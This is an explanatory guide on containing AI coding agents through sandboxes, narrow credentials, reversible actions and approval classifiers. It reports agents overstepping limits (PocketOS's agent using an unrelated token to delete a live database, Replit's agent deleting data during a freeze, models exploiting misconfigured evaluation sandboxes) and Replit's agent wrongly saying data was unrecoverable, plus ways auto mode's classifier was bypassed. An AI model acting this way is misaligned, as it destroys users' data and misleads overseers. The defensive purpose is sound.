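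A buyer should also find out what happens when a sandbox fails to start. In that case, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, although a setting can make it exit instead. METR's strict mode won't start an evaluation if it can't apply one of its controls. For unattended work, not starting is better, because no one is there to see a warning.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

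After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to running cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the test environment so that the agent can't take them. The tester must verify this setup before every evaluation. Trying to fetch any public web page from inside Irregular's environment would have revealed the open connection.

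The tester should also have the model attack its own sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely, and the model should have no internet access and ideally run inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends a long test because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a short test could miss a weakness that the model would find in only one run in a thousand.

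Testers must confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. Every prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and state the limits as instructions. Unlike the sealed network, the prompt's wording does not count as containment. A monitor should end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. When it reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, which shows why a check before each evaluation is worthwhile. None of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere. The practices do not apply to ordinary customers, whose models keep their safeguards, but a company could adopt most of the practices.

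### How AISI chooses a sandbox

AISI's published guidance leaves more to judgement. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* grades isolation separately for tools (which ones the model can use), host (how hard it would be to reach the host machine) and network (what the model can contact). A senior person and a technical lead agree on the right level for each evaluation. The toolkit offers containers for simple tests, software called Kubernetes for larger simulated systems, and virtual machines for high-risk work.

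Grading them separately prevents a strong score on one from hiding a weak score on another. AISI's July evaluation had strict host isolation but open network access. Its case-by-case method relied on someone revisiting an old judgement about internet access, and nobody did so in time. A fixed default like Anthropic's is less flexible, but it stays in force when people forget about it. AISI has since moved closer to this position. It is adding the detailed network controls already used in its other evaluations to its cyber tests, and it holds that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

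AISI's toolkit and METR both run the program that calls the model outside the sandbox and send commands in. The sandbox then doesn't need a connection even to the model's API, the one connection Anthropic's default allows. The outer program still has to read the sandbox's output, and AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use that output to attack the program.

### A worked configuration

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in a Python project. The agent must download about 40 packages from the internet and run the project's tests.

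| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Machine | A new virtual machine for each task, deleted afterwards |
| Model | Called from outside the machine, with no keys inside |
| Installation | A fixed script installs listed versions of the packages, through a proxy that permits GET requests to pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org |
| Project | A copy arrives after installation, and no folder connects to the host |
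| Agent's work | No network access, including name lookups |
| Result | A list of code changes, which a person reviews before anyone runs them |

The machine is disconnected from the internet before the project is copied onto it, because some packages run their own code during installation and a malicious one could send out any files it found while online. It could still tamper with the project's code, so a person has to review the changes. If the agent needs another package, it stops and asks, and someone adds the package to the script and rebuilds the machine.

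The company should then test the configuration from inside the sandbox, running commands the same way the agent does. This is easy to get wrong. In Claude Code, for instance, a command that the user types at the special shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the agent's limits.

1. During installation, download a listed package. This should work, which shows that later failures come from the rules and not from a broken network.
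2. Still during installation, try a POST request to pypi.org and a GET request to an unlisted site. Both should fail.
3. After installation, try to reach a harmless public site by name and another by numerical address. Both should fail.
4. Look up a name under a domain the company owns, and check that domain's server for the query. None should arrive. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that name lookups may still leak when web requests fail.
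5. Try the company's internal addresses and 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines can request credentials. All should fail.
6. Search for a marker file that a colleague has placed on the host, and for any keys in the machine's files and settings. The search should find nothing.
7. Disable the proxy and start a new task. The installation should stop with an error instead of connecting directly.

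A script can run all of these checks in a few minutes, so the company can repeat them before each batch of tasks and after every change to the setup. The checks can't rule out an unknown flaw in the virtualisation software. An agent that found one would reach the host, so the host should not hold anything valuable either.

### Why people switch sandboxes off

Sandboxes often break tools that otherwise work. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, most database programs can't connect even to permitted sites, and several common cloud tools fail on macOS. The errors can look like ordinary network faults, such as a failed lookup of a site's name. A developer with a deadline may find it quicker to turn the sandbox off than to work out which rule caused the error.

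When Cursor tested its sandbox, agents often kept retrying the same blocked command, so Cursor had to make the restrictions clearer to them. Claude Code can offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and a user who has seen several harmless failures may agree without much thought.

When a tool doesn't work inside the sandbox, the usual fix is to exempt it. Anthropic warns that an exempt command has the user's full access, and that Claude may be able to edit a file and then have the exempt tool run it. If adding one folder or site to the permitted list is enough to make the tool work, that is safer.

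Product design can also push people towards weaker settings by interrupting them more often in safer ones. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user complained that Cursor kept asking for approval in the mode that permits only listed sites. A reply confirmed this and explained that the mode allowing all sites, the least safe option, does not ask.

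NVIDIA recommends that users approve every exception each time it arises, and considers a single approval that covers many later runs inadequate. This makes each action safer, but it adds to the interruptions that make people stop using the sandbox.

Claude Code lets an employer require developers to use the sandbox. Administrators can also prevent the program from starting without it and forbid rerunning commands outside it. Before turning these settings on, they should try the team's usual tools inside the sandbox and add the few folders and sites those tools need. Otherwise, developers may switch to another agent that the company does not control.

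## Limiting credentials and making actions reversible

A sandbox cannot protect an outside service if the agent can contact that service and has a working key for it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used such a key to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses.

### How PocketOS lost its database

Much of what we know comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where the company tries out changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway,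 the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed a Railway credential to do this, and it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also had permission to delete storage. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume, including the live database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

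The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild these records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in contact with Crane. Railway had a second set of backups at another site, kept for disasters such as a data centre failure. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the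 API and delayed the deletion of backups.

Railway confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Crane is the only source for the nine-second figure and the details of the task.

The two accounts conflict over whether Crane could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a token for a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Most of these limit where the token works but not what it can do there, so a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

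Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which may have little to do with what caused the action. Crane says that he and Cursor had both given the agent safety rules, so this is another case in which written instructions did not stop an agent.

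### What would have prevented the loss

PocketOS or Railway could have stopped the loss at any of six points.

| What happened | What would have stopped the loss |
|---|---|
| An agent working on test systems could change live ones | Separate accounts for test and live systems |
| It searched the files and found a token | Keys stored where the agent cannot read them |
| An old token still worked | Tokens that expire within hours |
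| A token for managing domains could delete storage | Tokens limited by action and environment |
| The API deleted the volume at once | A delay before deletion |
| The backups disappeared with the data | Backups under different credentials |

Separating test and live systems only works if they share no storage and the test system holds no key to the live one. Keeping keys away from the agent is harder, because some sandboxes let an agent read nearly every file on the computer. One solution is a small program outside the sandbox that holds the key and adds it to requests that the company permits. The agent can then use the service without seeing the key, so it can't copy the key or reuse it elsewhere.

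Short-lived tokens make it less likely that an agent will find a working one in a forgotten file, but they don't reduce what an agent can do with a token that still works. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk. Abdelwahab writes that an agent cannot go rogue through this connection because it offers only a fixed set of tools. That may be true, but an agent that finds an older token can still bypass the connection and call the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did.

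The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be long enough for somebody to notice the loss. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closes for the weekend will find out too late. PocketOS noticed quickly because its whole service had stopped, but an archive that people open once a month needs a much longer delay. The agent's credential must also not allow the agent to shorten the delay or empty the trash.

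Backups need their own account, with a key that is never stored on the agent's machine. They are the most valuable item in the table because they also protect against human mistakes, hardware failures and flaws that nobody has thought of. PocketOS had a usable copy at another site, but Crane couldn't restore it himself and didn't know whether Railway could. A business can rely on a backup only if it has recently tested restoring from it and the test succeeded.

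### Replit, Kiro and a television season

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined that its preview and live versions shared a database. The missing safeguard was a separate database for each version, which Replit introduced within days.

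The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he did. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently, so staff should have recovery instructions that do not come from the agent. Replit later gave its agent access to the company's backup documentation and added a one-click restore.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about a disputed incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Four people told the newspaper that in December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was then down for 13 hours. According to the report, the agent had the same permissions as the engineer involved, who did not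 need a second person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the outage affected one service in one region and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. But least privilege was missing in both accounts, since Amazon says the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, whoever chose to delete the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

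In October 2026, an AI agent was blamed for a deletion that it probably had nothing to do with. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed a report by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that a production company had let an agent into its server and that the agent had erased a fully edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere on the channel TV4. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. A working backup of the edited version would have protected the season whether a person or an agent deleted it.

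### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege covers more than which services an agent can log in to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of the request, the data that comes back, and what the agent can pass to a subagent.

Take an agent that handles returns for a shop. It can see the refund tool but not the payroll system. It can use the refund tool only after the warehouse has logged a return, and can send money only to the original card, up to the price of the item. It sees only the last four digits of the card. If it starts a subagent to look up postage costs, the subagent can't issue refunds.

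Few organisations come close to granting only the permissions that are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of their permissions. It also reports that connecting an agent to GitHub with an older type of token that covers code repositories gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. The agent can use these tools in every repository the user can access, even if the user wanted help with only one project.

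An agent with more permissions than it needs may use the extra ones unnecessarily. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

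The researchers also sometimes made the narrow tools fail with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The agent at PocketOS also looked for a stronger credential after meeting an obstacle. Newer models may be more restrained, but Yang and colleagues found that instructions helped only a little once tools began to fail, so it is safer to take the powerful tool away.

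### When an action counts as undone

An undo button doesn't make an action reversible in every sense. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring what an agent has changed: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

PocketOS met only the first condition. Railway had a complete copy, but Crane needed Railway to restore it, and the rental businesses spent a Saturday without their bookings before Railway did so.

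Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. In some of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, another person added to a file after an agent had changed it. Restoring the saved file removed both the agent's change and the person's addition. Software that merged the versions kept the later work if the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Similarly, a shop that restores last night's database will lose every order placed since then, so it should restore only the records that the agent changed.

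Preparing to undo an action before taking it avoids some of these problems. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, builds each tool in three parts. In a tool that deletes a database, the first part saves the database's structure and contents, the second deletes it, and the third can rebuild it from the saved copy. The system discards that copy once the agent's session has finished and its work is final, so the tool can't undo the deletion after that.

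An email to an outsider or a payment cannot be undone. CoAgent labels the tools for such actions unrecoverable and delays the actions until the agents ahead in its order have finished. Most products are less careful. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

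### Messages, publications and payments

A company can take down a page that exposed customers' addresses, but other people may already have copied them. It may also need the recipient's cooperation to get a payment back. Limits on actions like these, and on sending emails, have to work before the action takes effect.

The simplest limit is to let the agent prepare an action without completing it. It can write an email and leave it in the drafts folder, or build a new page on a private preview site. For commands, a dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. If the task is to delete three old products and the dry run lists 3,000, a fixed rule can block the command. The company should check that the dry run really changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database query beginning with SELECT, the command for reading data, may call a function that changes something.

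A holding period delays an action, which then goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. An email might wait for 15 minutes and a payment until the next working day. The action is fully reversible until the period ends, but this only helps if a person or a monitoring program checks the queue in time.

Rate limits only slow the damage, but they work even when nobody is watching the agent. Suppose an agent starts emailing 5,000 customers about a sale that doesn't exist. If the mail service accepts only 20 messages an hour from the agent and someone notices after two hours, 40 customers have received the false offer. Without the limit, all 5,000 might have received it within minutes.

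Spending caps limit the average loss in the formula for expected loss. The bank or payment service should enforce caps on both single payments and the daily total. A prepaid account that doesn't refill automatically is stricter still.

Payment companies now build such limits into the credentials they give to agents. In September 2025, Stripe introduced Shared Payment Tokens for purchases that AI agents make for customers. Each token works only with a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, and the agent never handles the customer's card number. An agent that misreads a page could still buy the wrong shoes, but it couldn't use the same token at another shop.

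### Permissions for an agent that maintains a shop's website

Suppose a small online shop wants an agent to update its product pages, fix faults and handle simple refunds. The owner could start with these permissions and adjust the numbers to the size of the business.

| Action | Permission | Limit | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read product pages, stock levels and error logs | Allowed | Read-only account that hides customers' details | Nothing to undo |
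| Edit product text and images | Allowed | No scripts or payment forms, 30 pages a day | Restore the previous version of the page |
| Change a price | Allowed | Within 10% of a list price that the agent cannot edit | Restore the price, then honour or cancel orders already placed |
| Hide a product | Allowed | 10 products a day | Show it again |
| Delete a product or image | Marks it for deletion | 30-day delay that the agent cannot shorten | Remove the mark |
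| Update the website's software | On a test copy only | Staff install it on the live site | Reinstall the old version and reverse any database changes |
| Email customers | Drafts only | Staff send the message | Impossible once sent |
| Refund an order | Allowed | Original card only, $40 per order, $200 a day | Usually impossible, so the cap limits the loss |
| Export customer records, create keys, or change domains, payout accounts or backups | Refused | None needed | Nothing to undo |

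The price limit is measured from a fixed list price because a limit on each change would be much weaker. If the agent could cut the current price by 10% every day, it could reduce a $100 item to about $48 in a week without breaking the rule.

If the agent issued false refunds throughout a three-day weekend, the refund limits would cap the shop's loss at $600. An owner who finds that too much can lower the limits or check the refunds more often. Most other losses are harder to estimate. For instance, a wrong product description may lead to returns and complaints even after staff restore the page.

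These limits have to be set in the shop's software, the payment service and the hosting account, as well as in the agent's instructions. Many services offer only a single permission to "edit products", which covers text, prices and deletion. In that case, the owner can put a small program between the agent and the service. The program holds the real key, checks each request against the table and counts the day's refunds. The agent must have no other way to reach the service, or it may bypass the program.

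Some rows in the table affect each other. An agent with permission to read customers' addresses and edit public pages could publish the addresses by mistake, so the table lists addresses as hidden from the agent. An agent with permission to create keys could issue itself one with broader permissions and bypass the limits in every other row.

### What narrow permissions cost

Some limits make an agent stop so often that it is not much use. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of 1,209 ordinary tasks and found that their access rules would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per task. They also tried saving a copy before certain file changes so that those changes would no longer need approval, but few actions qualified, and this removed only one request.

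Many of the limits in this section don't interrupt anyone. Separate backups and delayed deletion let an agent work as before. An owner who sets a spending cap slightly above what the agent spends on the busiest normal day will rarely be interrupted by it. All six measures would have let the PocketOS agent do its routine task in the test environment, but it would have had to report the faulty credential instead of working around it, which is what Crane would have wanted.

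Removing unused permissions also takes little effort. The owner can record which permissions an agent uses over a few ordinary weeks and withdraw the rest. Some of the withdrawn permissions will be needed for rare jobs, such as a yearly stocktake, and staff can grant those for the day.

In an Anthropic study, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. This suggests that a company could hold back every such action and leave more than 99% of an agent's calls alone. In the same study, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Both estimates rest on limited information, and a safeguard may be weak, but most of the agents' work was evidently compatible with some kind of limit.

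Narrow permissions cause more problems when nobody can predict what the agent will need. An agent that repairs server faults at night may have to restart machines, change settings and move data, so a narrow permission could prolong an outage. The company can issue it a stronger credential that works on only one server, expires after an hour and still doesn't allow it to delete data or backups. This takes more work to set up than a permanent administrator key, and occasionally a repair will have to wait for a person.

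Companies should therefore count the attacks that their limits stop and also, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends, the legitimate requests that they refuse. If the limits refuse the same legitimate request every week, they are too narrow. The wording of a refusal matters too, as Cursor found with its sandbox. The error message should state that the limit is deliberate, name the person who can change it and tell the agent to continue with the rest of its task.

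## Deciding which actions need approval

An agent with narrow permissions can still do things that are right on one day and wrong on another. The shop's agent is allowed to hide ten products a day, which is sensible after a safety recall but costly in the week before Christmas. A person or another system has to judge such actions before they run.

| Who decides | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
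| A person, for every action | Short tasks with a few important steps | Attention fades as requests pile up |
| A person, for a plan | Catching a wrong aim before work starts | The agent may meet something the plan left out |
| Fixed rules | Actions that are always safe or never acceptable | Rules ignore what the user wanted |
| An action classifier | Long tasks with many varied steps | It misses some harmful actions and blocks some safe ones |
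| Nobody | Work on disposable copies in a sealed sandbox | The agent's judgement is the only protection |

The last option is risky on live systems, especially when instructions are vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off confirmation and gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine infrastructure jobs, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. The agents were barely more hesitant when the wording signalled a shared or live system.

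### Approval fatigue

People who must answer many requests stop reading them closely, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. By itself, that figure is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

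Users also cannot judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

Programmers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, of whom 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without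 close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show each changed line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The sample was not representative, and the developers were describing their own habits.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

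In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval with the action classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode". The company was evaluating its own product, and the comparison appeared in a post announcing that it would make auto mode the default.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic gave the classifier the same commands.

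| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the two checks had erred independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both. A company that adds a human check to a classifier therefore shouldn't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many commands will get past both.

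Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the start.

The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the study could do real damage. Someone protecting their own customer database would probably do better than 13.6%, but the study can't show how much better. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, so its results apply less to commands whose danger depends on what the user wanted.

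People did far better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They answered only 18 requests, each describing in plain language what the assistant would do, including any amount of money, recipient or private data involved.

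In a second group, a model allowed eight actions itself and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, of which participants approved 46%. A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were then asked about.

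Participants may have approved some of these actions because they didn't consider them overreach. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet unrelated to the trip.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

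The comparison leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own mode at that time, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

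### How the classifier decides

Anthropic described the system in March 2026. Each action passes through up to four steps.

1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read, as well as file edits inside the project folder.
2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast first stage. It answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
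4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user, or stops if no user is present.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain injected instructions. This leaves the classifier without facts it may need. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or guessed it. By August, Anthropic had restored some of this context, such as whether a code repository is public.

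Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. A later release extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so most new users now encounter the classifier before they see a permission request.

### What Anthropic measured in March

These results, again from the vendor's own tests, cover three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
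|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more of the harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

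The check missed nine of the 52 actions, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The invented company's expected loss with this check, $8,500 a day, could therefore be from about $4,700 to $15,000. The sample also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed, because the 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

With the 0.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier would wrongly block about 400 of the company's 100,000 daily actions and correctly block less than one a day. If a person reviewed every blocked action, they would see nearly 500 harmless requests for each harmful one, and approval fatigue would return. Sending blocked actions back to the agent avoids this, as long as the agent doesn't find a harmful route that the classifier allows.

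### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

A month later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of infrastructure work: deleting code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the request authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

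Much of the difference from 17% comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic collected examples of overreach from ordinary work, while Ji, Li and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side under almost identical names. For example, one user wanted to cancel job-dev-4812-a, and the agent had to leave job-dev-4812-s alone. A classifier without access to the list of jobs and their owners is unlikely to distinguish the permitted target from the forbidden one. The researchers warn against comparing the two rates directly.

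Auto mode also never sent some actions to its classifier. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, and when an agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files instead. Fixed rules allow such edits, so all 51 harmful ones went through. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it did judge (70.3%), so the exemption for file edits explains only part of the gap. Few projects keep live records in their folders, but many keep files there that control live servers.

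The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it judged, so making it stricter is not a simple fix. It was weakest when the request named a single target. Auto mode missed 94.4% of harmful actions in those cases, possibly because a command that affects one item looks routine. The test, from April, used one model and ran each request once, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. A credential that works only on the user's own jobs would have blocked many of the harmful actions without any need to interpret the request.

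### Judging effects instead of commands

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project's settings determine which files it deletes, and those files could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several approval systems handle such hidden effects, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. In one set of tasks, auto mode reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. In another, where a tool with an innocent name hid the harmful code, the share fell only from 71.6% to 62.7%.

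The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access. A model then reviews a list of the changes, and the sandbox either keeps them or returns to its earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% in the first set of tasks and 7.8% in the second. Caper blocked the necessary command in only 1% of otherwise identical tasks whose tools were harmless.

These researchers were also testing their own product, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper worked. Such an attacker could write a script that does nothing harmful until it detects that it is outside the sandbox. A trial run also can't undo an email or a payment, so Caper has to block outside connections while it tests a command. But for work on local files, a list of effects would also help a human reviewer, who can learn no more from the words "make clean" than a classifier can.

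### The prompt-injection comparison that Anthropic paid for

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which outside content was designed to make the agent do something harmful, such as leaking data or committing fraud, and ran each scenario ten times.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
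|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the test can't show how much the classifier helps. Codex's automatic review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, without the protections that each company builds into its own. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

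If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4% by the 3/n rule. But each scenario was run ten times, and counting each scenario once raises the bound to about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting them to the current one.

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download some files before running the tests. The second package steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this, because the command looks like normal setup.

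The classifier looked weaker in another outside test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks were ones Anthropic had never seen, and the strengthened version caught about half of those that the original had missed.

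### Approving a plan

A person can also approve the agent's whole plan before the work begins. The agent looks around without changing anything and lists the steps it intends to take, and the person accepts, corrects or rejects the list. Developers already supervise agents this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews that identified four forms of oversight: planning together, limits set beforehand, live monitoring and later review.

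Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. People evidently read plans more critically, but they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking a design. Anthropic does not report how many dangerous plans users catch.

Plans also go out of date. At PocketOS, the agent was doing routine work on a test system and decided to delete a volume only after it ran into a credential problem, so a plan written beforehand would have looked harmless. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the steps in it, and the agent should have to ask before doing anything else. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

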